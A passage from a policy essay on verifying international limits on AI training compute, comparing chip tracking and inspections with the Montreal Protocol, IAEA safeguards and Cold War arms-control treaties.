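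One such method is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A developer could train a large model above the limit, keep it private and sell a smaller model trained below the limit. A rule that covers only models on sale would miss the large model. A limit on every training run would cover it, provided inspectors knew it existed. If the developer instead used a large model published by someone in another country, the developer might not break any limit.

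Spreading a training run over several sites makes it harder to find, without reducing the FLOP it requires. In ordinary training, the chips exchange information after every step, which requires very fast connections. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. For a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, a full set of changes takes up 144 gigabytes. If a step lasts ten seconds, sending that much after every step requires a connection of about 115 gigabits a second. Sending it every 100 steps reduces this to about 1.2 gigabits a second, and compressing the changes reduces it further.

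*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports the training of a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, by participants who could join and leave freely. It was the largest collaborative run of its kind up to then, and the model did about as well as models of similar scale trained in a single data center. Training on about 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a proposal to ban initial training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, only about twice what this run used. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be about 200 times what it used, and there is less evidence that distributed training works at that scale.

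Compute accounting still works at every declared site, since each must explain its own chip-hours. Distributed training mainly helps violators who use undeclared chips or sites too small for inspectors to monitor. It also helps those who split their work among cloud companies that don't share records. One analysis that Ansari cites shows how a customer could present a run of 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as 58 separate runs of 10<sup>22</sup>.

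Scher and Thiergart would limit the connections instead. For example, the chips within each group of 128 could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which would be enough to send text to customers but too slow for training across groups. Ansari doubts that this will work for long, citing research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. The parties could keep lowering the limit, but eventually it would interfere with the permitted work.

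A limit on training also does not cover computation at the time of use. A model can reason longer before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts, and a test can recognize a correct solution, 22 independent attempts give it a 90 percent chance of success with no additional training FLOP. Compute accounting could also cover this computation, but only where it uses thousands of chips.

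Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computation is likely to work indefinitely. They think inspectors could instead track the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. That would be a more modest aim than permanently preventing anyone from building a dangerous model, and inspectors would have to keep up with the largest developers.

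## Few producers: CFC makers, enrichment plants and chip factories

Counting CFCs at the factories that made them was much easier than counting them in millions of refrigerators. Many proposals for limiting AI use the same idea, because very few companies can make the chips. The argument has four premises:

1. Few producers make the product.
2. A new producer would need a lot of time and money to get started.
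3. Monitors can follow the product after it leaves the factory.
4. The governments of the producing countries cooperate.

If one of these four premises is false, a violator may be able to avoid the count. CFCs, enriched uranium and AI chips each satisfy some of them, but not all.

### CFC plants

In the mid-1980s fewer than 20 companies made most of the world's CFCs, with plants in roughly 20 countries. Du Pont made about a quarter of the world total and half of American output. The United States and Western Europe together made about three quarters of the world total, so a few governments had authority over most of the production. CFCs were only about 2 percent of Du Pont's sales, and the company hoped to sell the substitutes. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

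But starting a new CFC plant didn't take much time or rare equipment. CFC-11 is made through a fairly simple reaction between hydrogen fluoride and carbon tetrachloride, an ordinary industrial chemical. While industrialized countries closed their plants, China and India expanded production, and by about 2000 they were the two largest producers. Four companies made CFCs in India, while China had dozens of plants, many of them small.

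Oversight of the known plants became stricter. In 1999 the protocol's Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants in stages, with payments that depended on outside audits. Auditors could compare a plant's declared output with the raw materials it used. Each tonne of CFC-11 takes at least 1.12 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, so a plant that used 1,120 tonnes could have made up to 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11. If it declared only 800, its operator would have to explain the difference. But such audits cover only the plants that auditors know about, and the later CFC-11 emissions from eastern China probably came from others.

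### Uranium at declared enrichment plants

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations need 3 to 5 percent and bombs usually about 90, so a plant has to enrich the uranium, normally by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. Four companies have well over 90 percent of the world's commercial capacity: Russia's Rosatom, the British-Dutch-German company Urenco, China's CNNC and France's Orano. Japan and Brazil have small civilian plants, and India, Pakistan and North Korea enrich uranium for military use.

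The operator of a declared plant divides the site into areas and gives the IAEA an itemized list of the nuclear material in each one. The list gives the type, quantity, form and exact location of the material, and any changes since the last report (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors weigh some of the steel cylinders that hold the uranium, take samples, and put seals on cylinders that should stay closed. They then check whether the amounts add up.

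For example, a plant might receive 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium containing 7,110 kilograms of uranium-235. It ships 123 tonnes enriched to 4 percent, which contain about 4,920 kilograms of uranium-235, and keeps 877 tonnes of waste at 0.25 percent, which contain the other 2,190. The IAEA expects measurement errors of about 0.2 percent at enrichment plants, or 14 kilograms here. It treats 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium as enough for a possible bomb, so inspectors would notice a loss of that size. At a plant five times as large, the normal error would be about 71 kilograms, and inspectors could easily miss such a loss if they relied on the accounts alone.

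The accounts also don't show uranium that was never entered in them, or whether the operator briefly enriched some uranium to a higher level. Inspectors therefore visit the centrifuge halls at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles can reveal the highest enrichment level reached in the building. The inspections concentrate on states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Much of the largest producers' capacity, in Russia and China, is not routinely inspected.

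### The Khan network and Iran's hidden plants

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company that supplied Urenco. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment program. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, and a factory in Malaysia made many of the parts. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying some of those parts diverted to Italy, and two months later Libya gave up its program.

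Urenco's governments had monitored the enriched uranium, but the network sold the means to make it. Ordinary precision workshops could produce most of the parts, often without knowing what they were for.

Iran used centrifuges at sites it had not declared. An Iranian opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002. The next year IAEA inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran, although Iran had renovated it before letting them take samples. In 2009 the United States, the United Kingdom and France revealed another plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges.

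Centrifuge plants are hard to find partly because they use little electricity. A modern commercial plant needs about 250,000 kilowatt-hours to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, an average of 29 kilowatts over a year. A plant with machines ten times less efficient would need 290 kilowatts, still less than a hundredth of the 40 megawatts needed for a 100-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on H100 chips. If training runs were limited to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundred times less, hidden AI sites would be about as hard to find by their power use as hidden centrifuge plants.

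### Chip factories

AI chips satisfy the first two premises better than CFCs or uranium. TSMC in Taiwan makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Nearly all of that memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet light machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

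New chip factories take years to build, even for the market leader, TSMC, which began its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production only in late 2024. Stolen drawings would probably help much less than they helped Khan, because a chip factory also depends on machines that very few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. If the FLOP limit were someday lowered so far that simpler chips were sufficient to break it, secret factories might become possible, but they would still be easier to find than the data centers using the chips. As a last resort, the parties could halt production at the known factories.

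China is the main exception. Its largest chip maker, SMIC, produces advanced chips for Huawei with older printing machines, which takes more steps and wastes more chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls restrict its most important ways of expanding.

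But a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's production could still be a lot of computing power. If Nvidia's yearly production equaled 10 million H100s, Huawei's would equal 400,000, enough for 13 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each. An agreement would therefore need monitors at Chinese factories as well as in Taiwan. Export controls have slowed China's chip industry but also given China a strong reason to build one that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. An independent industry would make Chinese cooperation more important.

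### After the factory gate

The three products differ most in what happens to them after they leave the factory.

| Product | What happens to it | How officials can identify it | What a diversion leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Escape within months, or stay in foam and appliances for decades | New and recycled CFCs are the same molecule | Mismatched trade reports, and eventually gas in the air |
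| Enriched uranium | Goes to a fuel factory and then a reactor, usually under inspection throughout | Weight, enrichment and numbered cylinders | Broken seals or a gap in the accounts |
| AI chips | Work for years and can change owners several times | Serial numbers | Missing servers or mismatched trade reports |

Chips have one advantage over uranium, because inspectors can count them individually without measurement error. Krawec suggests that data center operators could submit lists of their hardware, like the IAEA's lists of nuclear material, but thinks this is unlikely soon because no international body can require it.

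American export controls show how hard it is to track chips without such a body. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain and said the chips were diverted by "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

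The best documented dispute involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia found about 86,000 of them but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate that Megaspeed had not seemed to want Nvidia to look in all the boxes.

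So the fate of those 50,000 chips is uncertain, even though a supplier with complete sales records looked for them. If they were H100s, 29,000 of them would be enough for a 100-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Electricity needs sometimes make a declared destination implausible. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. In that case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centers together had only a few hundred.

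Trade statistics allow the same check as under the Montreal Protocol, where every shipment should appear in two governments' reports. According to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024–2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At Megaspeed's average price of about $34,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would be around 95,000 chips. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as goods that only passed through Malaysia.

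*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also used Chinese government records and traced restricted chips through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries. Such records exist partly because the trade breaks American rules but not Chinese ones. If China joined an agreement and then cheated, it would have a strong reason to keep the imports out of its statistics. But an agreement would also oblige China to help catch smugglers, which it has little reason to do now.

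Grunewald cites a report that intermediaries moved about 240,000 banned chips into China in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, some of which may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up there, enough power for 37 of the 40-megawatt training runs at once. Both figures are less reliable than a count, but even a tenth of that 1.5 gigawatts would be a serious failure for an agreement with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

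### Checking where a chip is

A chip could help show its own location. In a ping check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 kilometers. The nearest part of China is about 1,900 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in China would take at least 19 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key to a device near the server.

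A chip that is switched off doesn't reply. According to Huang, chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, so a missing reply could mean either smuggling or an unfinished building, and someone would still have to go and check which.

The United States has no law requiring location checks yet, but one may pass soon. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the last key senator agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. Under the act, the Commerce Department would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. The industry's trade association called such tracking "potentially infeasible", but a congressman says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry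 Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026).

The version that a House committee passed in March might not lead to pings. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose periodic audits instead, and that these need not be random or unannounced. A company that knows the date of an audit can bring the chips back for the day. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Nvidia already plans to make smaller cloud companies outside the United States install software that can track its chips.

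### Using chips from another country

A Chinese company that can rent chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them. Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, describes a New York Times investigation of Aivres, the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia in less than two years, and Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used the servers. A location check would not flag these servers, because they are where they are supposed to be.

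On November 19, 2026, a new American rule extended the controls to remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now generally requires a license too, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

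The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American government's measure of computing speed. An H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so a data center could provide Chinese customers with about 760 H100s before crossing the threshold. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That exceeds the strictest proposed limit on training, but a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take the same chips more than ten years.

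A developer could try renting 760 chips from each of 38 unrelated data centers. The rule adds together sites that work as a single network, but each operator may not know that its customer is also renting from the other 37. The customer could also hide its Chinese parent behind a company registered elsewhere. The threshold is precise, but enforcing it depends on what suppliers know about their customers, which monitors can't see from outside.

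### Coal, oil and gas at the mine and the well

No company dominates fossil fuel production the way TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking. China alone has thousands of coal mines, and the United States has roughly 900,000 producing oil and gas wells. A small coal mine needs no rare technology. Several governments also depend on oil and gas for much of their income, so they have far more to lose from a limit than Du Pont had from giving up CFCs.

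Supporters of a fossil fuel treaty still propose limiting extraction instead of emissions, and counting fuel at the source has advantages. Sales and tax records already cover most of it. Companies also bring much of it together soon after extraction. Most of the oil refined in the United States, for example, passes through only about 130 refineries. Production is also concentrated in a few countries. China mines about half of the world's coal, and the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia together produce about 40 percent of its oil.

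A country's carbon dioxide emissions can be estimated from its total fuel supply, which is calculated in almost the same way as CFC consumption, with an adjustment for changes in stocks. Governments already use this method, the IPCC's "reference approach", to check their inventories. Reviewers compare the result with the sum of emissions from power stations, cars and other users, and the two usually agree to within about 5 percent.

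However, counting at the mine would not have prevented the largest known error, because China's missing coal came from gaps in small companies' data. Most coal also stays in the country that mined it, so no importing government has records that could reveal the omission. And a count of extracted fuel does not measure methane leaks or forest clearing.

An extraction limit would also depend on the governments with the most fuel to sell. Colombia, a large coal exporter, supports negotiating a treaty, but none of the world's largest producers does.

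## Secrecy and sovereignty: why states and firms resist inspection

Inspectors who could enter any building at any time could find stored warheads, secret CFC plants and undeclared AI chips. Such inspections would cost a good deal, but far less than an arms race. Governments almost never allow them, and some have refused even when they had nothing forbidden to hide.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain states' resistance to inspection by the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance may also help a rival in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman model how much transparency a deal needs and the most it can allow.

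### How much detection a deal needs

In the model, country B could arm in secret and country A tries to find out. B promises not to arm, and in return A gives B better terms in their other disputes. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and the two go back to an arms race or a war. With no inspectors, only A's own intelligence, the deal works if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

- δ (delta) is the discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 in the next period.
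- λ (lambda) is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ (tau) is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, what the two countries together save by making the deal.
- G is how much better off B is when armed than when caught and punished.
- k is what one period of secret effort costs B.

The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating. B loses its reward if the effort succeeds, because everyone then learns of the new weapons, or if the effort fails and A detects it. The right side is what B can expect to gain, minus the cost of trying.

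Suppose δ is 0.95, k is 0.02, S is 1 and G is 5. If λ is 0.10, the right side is 0.95 × 0.10 × 5 − 0.02 = 0.455. The left side reaches that value when τ is about 0.42, so A has to detect about 42 percent of unfinished efforts. If B is twice as fast, so that λ is 0.20, the right side is 0.93 and τ has to be about 0.97, which makes a fairly easy monitoring task nearly impossible.

With these numbers, even certain detection is not enough for a deal once λ exceeds about 0.204. Coe and Vaynman nevertheless argue that if inspections revealed nothing else, good enough monitoring would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Their argument assumes very short periods, in which B has little chance of success before A reacts. Governments that need months to react don't fit that assumption. The model also has no false alarms. They think a few would change little, but many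 would make a deal harder to sustain, since A would sometimes punish B when B hadn't cheated.

### How much inspection a deal can tolerate

If A's own intelligence is too weak, B can let inspectors in. This raises τ, but it may also improve A's prospects in a war. The model's second condition is therefore that what A could get by attacking, plus what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, must not exceed the total the two countries have to share. If it does, no division of that total will keep both in the deal.

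In another invented example, the disputed territory is worth 1 per period, or 20 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. A war would leave A with 13 and B with 6, and destroy the remaining 1. If λ is 0.10 and the other values are as before, the deal holds only if inspections raise what A would get from war from 13 to no more than about 13.5.

Suppose one method of inspection detects half of all secret efforts, raises A's value from war to 13.3 and lowers B's by the same amount. Both conditions hold. A more sensitive method detects 90 percent but raises A's value to 13.8, so the deal fails.

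### Iraq and the navies between the wars

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check. According to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, the inspectors removed most of the forbidden weapons capabilities. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections until the inspectors left in 1998.

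Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein resisted inspections to protect himself. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs, was also in charge of his personal safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

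American analysts came to believe that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it had weapons to hide, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). They had some reason to, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological program for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman say that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is hard to establish, because a government trying to remove Saddam might have rejected any deal that left him in power. But the case shows that refusing inspection can be weak evidence of cheating. Baker and colleagues mention that an AI agreement could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This would discourage obstruction but could also repeat the mistake made over Iraq.

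In the 1930s, the British Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to enforce the naval treaties, since foreign observers could watch the shipyards. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which the Admiralty feared would reveal how low British stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defenses in the Philippines. The great powers limited large warships for over a decade but never agreed on limits for land or air forces.

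Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but not that the trade-off caused the spending.

### From the Baruch Plan to "anytime, anywhere"

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear facilities and search for secret ones. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first and keep its veto. Its delegates also complained that the authority would interfere in the economies of sovereign states. They did not mention that the Soviet Union was building its own bomb, which inspectors might have discovered.

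In 1955 the Soviet government rejected President Eisenhower's proposal that each side let the other's aircraft photograph its territory, calling the flights spying. But in 1959 it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman take this as a sign that the Soviet government did not object to inspection on principle.

A secret American paper from 1963 gave two Soviet motives for resisting inspection. The main one was fear that inspectors would find targets for an attack on Soviet weapons. The other was a "fundamental objection" to any authority on Soviet territory that the leadership did not control. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, add that Soviet leaders expected that openness to Western audiences would weaken their authority at home.

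The United States usually asked for more inspection, but it sometimes proposed measures it would not have accepted itself because it was confident the Soviets would refuse. In 1984 the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a chemical weapons treaty to give inspectors unimpeded access to every military or government-owned facility. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept.

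The US government faced the same problem in the talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. These missiles traveled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss, so the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". As a treaty became likely, US officials realized that Soviet inspectors could demand to see factories that made stealth aircraft or radar. Critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have opened even a Kellogg's cereal plant to the Soviets. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all.

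The negotiators settled on narrower access, including permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that could tell the two apart by measuring the second stage through the missile's canister, without revealing much else about the SS-25. The Soviets later complained that its images were several centimeters larger than agreed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes another INF instrument, which distinguished missile types by the neutrons they gave off. American officials knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations but thought the risk acceptable.

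Soviet views had changed too. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff opposed inspections of conventional forces in Europe because foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, while the American proposal would have kept them at the gates. Less than a month before the signing in December, the United States was still trying to exclude some of its own sites from inspection.

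### Domestic politics as a rival explanation

Many scholars blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Hawks demand more verification than the other side will accept, and a government can't ratify a treaty without their votes. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have this power only because inspection is dangerous. If inspection revealed nothing except compliance, both governments could agree to as much of it as the most suspicious hawk wanted.

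This is a good answer to people who oppose a treaty because they fear cheating. It doesn't work for people who want the weapons, since they would oppose the limit even if monitoring were perfect. They might still raise doubts about the other side's compliance, because that is more respectable than admitting they don't want to comply themselves.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* gives domestic politics a larger role, using a catalogue of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat will not sign anything. If political upheaval in the rival country lowers that to 50 percent, a deal may be worth trying, but only with strong monitoring. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union both had reasons to be unsure of each other. The United States was dealing with a new Soviet leadership, while Soviet advisers were trying to interpret President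 Reagan's falling popularity after the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

The INF case doesn't clearly show whether the change in inspection methods or the change in Soviet leadership made inspections acceptable, because the two happened at about the same time. The scanner made inspections safer, but the Soviet leaders also had to want them.

### Trade secrets and foreign judgment

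Chemical companies want secrecy for commercial rather than military reasons, because they don't want competitors to know how much they produce. This was a problem under the Montreal Protocol because some countries had only one or two CFC makers. If a country's only producer made 13,000 tonnes of CFC-113, the national figure would reveal the company's exact output.

At their first meeting, in 1989, the parties agreed that governments would report each chemical separately, but that the Secretariat would publish only totals for groups of chemicals when the details were confidential. A party could ask to see another's confidential figures if it promised in writing to protect them. Companies could accept this because they only needed to keep their secrets from competitors, and commercial secrets lose value with time. But where only totals were published, outside researchers could not check the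 figures for each chemical against measurements of the air.

At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the United States offered to help raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, on condition that large emitters accept transparency. China was willing to report on its climate policies but refused international verification of those it paid for itself, which it considered an infringement of its sovereignty. An outside audit would have revealed few military secrets, but it might have exposed gaps in China's coal statistics, and foreign governments could have used critical findings to demand deeper emissions cuts.

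The compromise limited international verification to policies that foreign money supported. For its other policies, China accepted "international consultations and analysis" under rules that respected national sovereignty. Six years later, the Paris Agreement promised every country a "non-intrusive, non-punitive" review. This wording made the review acceptable by limiting the consequences of a bad result, whereas the INF scanner had limited what inspectors could see. A promise of no penalties would not have reassured Saddam Hussein about his bodyguards, just as a better scanner would not have satisfied China at Copenhagen.

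AI inspections would raise all three objections. The table pairs each with an earlier remedy and a possible equivalent for AI.

| Objection | Earlier remedy | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Military espionage | INF scanner that measured one part of a missile | Power meters that show how much the chips work, but not on what |
| Loss of trade secrets | Published totals and confidential details under the Montreal Protocol | Tests of a model that keep its weights secret |
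| Foreign judgment | Paris reviews without penalties | A joint panel, with the consequences of a violation agreed in advance |

### What an inspector could learn about AI

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. To check the size of a run, a monitor might want to know how many chips a data center has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts would show how quickly a country could assemble computing power for a military project, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do national-security work. Even a monthly total could reveal how often a company starts new experiments.

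Locations are sensitive because spies and saboteurs could use them, but states have disclosed them before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Model weights are a more serious problem, because an inspector who copied them would have the finished model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists American fears of Chinese espionage among the main obstacles to bringing the leading AI states into one forum.

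Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from the same data. The inspected state therefore releases less, so the monitor is less certain and asks for more. Domestic opponents then cite the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems could learn from records the monitor has kept.

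The example with two inspection methods shows that a stronger method can ruin a deal. The parties could agree to use the weaker one instead, provided that the inspected state can make sure the monitor collects only the agreed data and does not store it for later analysis. Daley's argument is strongest where nobody can guarantee this. So far it is an argument about incentives, with no AI agreement to test it on, and in the case of the INF scanner, technology had the opposite effect. Daley proposes aiming for "filterability", meaning that the inspected party can check what a monitor collected, kept and passed on, but considers it unproven that this can work against a determined state.

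### Managed access and separate buildings

Under managed access, inspectors may enter a sensitive site, but the host can protect things unrelated to the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets the host remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may also limit how many rooms inspectors can choose to enter, and restrict their chemical tests to showing whether forbidden substances are present. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance in another way. Governments did not use the convention's procedure for surprise inspections in its first 25 years, so they have had little chance to see how well managed access works in a serious dispute.

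In a data center, the host could cover screens and customers' names while inspectors count chips and check seals. Suppose a building has 100 server rooms and five of them contain a forbidden training run. Inspectors who choose ten rooms at random have a 42 percent chance of entering at least one of the five. If the host is allowed to close any five rooms, it will close those five, and the chance falls to zero. The right to protect secrets therefore must not include a right to keep inspectors out of particular rooms entirely.

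Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI data centers away from military sites and from other data centers, so that inspectors have fewer unrelated secrets to discover. This would help most with new buildings. A company that already runs commercial and military work on the same chips would have to move one of them.

States could also reveal sensitive information gradually. In past proposals for North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, the United States asked for a full list of weapons and facilities at the start. An attacker could use such a list to choose targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) proposes that a state commit to the complete list in encrypted form and reveal one part at a time as the agreement proceeds. The state could not secretly change the entries it had yet to reveal, but the method can't show that the original list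 was complete. A state could declare its AI data centers in the same way.

### Third parties and proofs

An international body could inspect both sides and report only whether each is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to find violations and keep their secrets, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that inspectors would keep its secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would create a joint technical body but let the United States and China continue their own verification. Doing their own checks would give each country some protection if the body were biased, but wouldn't stop the other from placing spies in it.

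Zero-knowledge proofs, the approach that researchers have adapted for inspecting warheads, would reduce the need to trust anyone with secrets. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply it to AI models as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the type of test and the design of the model.
2. The developer sends a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them.
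3. The auditor chooses the test questions. The developer can no longer adjust the weights to suit them.
4. The developer runs the test and sends the score, with a proof that the committed weights really produced it.
5. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights or the training data.

Generating proofs for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds, and checking them took less than half a second. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method designed for models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

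These methods prove what a model does on given inputs, but not how much computation its training took, which is what a FLOP limit would require. Proving the training itself is much slower. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition model. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as early prototypes. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that researchers have established theoretical limits on how much a short check can verify when a computation consults outside data, even if nothing needs to stay secret.

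A faster proof, like the warhead tests, would apply only to what the developer presents. It also wouldn't satisfy a government that objects to foreign judgment, because someone would still have to decide whether a failed proof was a violation or a technical fault, and what happens next. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, which would prevent a rival from imposing penalties alone. But if the accused state were one of those parties, it could block its own punishment, much as the Soviet Union wanted to be able to do in 1946.

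## Time: is cheating found before it pays?

An accused state doesn't have to block its punishment if it can delay it long enough. If a violation pays off in three months and the other parties argue about the evidence for four, detecting it has not prevented anything. An agreement that relies on stopping violators therefore has to pass a test:

detection delay + time to confirm + time to respond < breakout time

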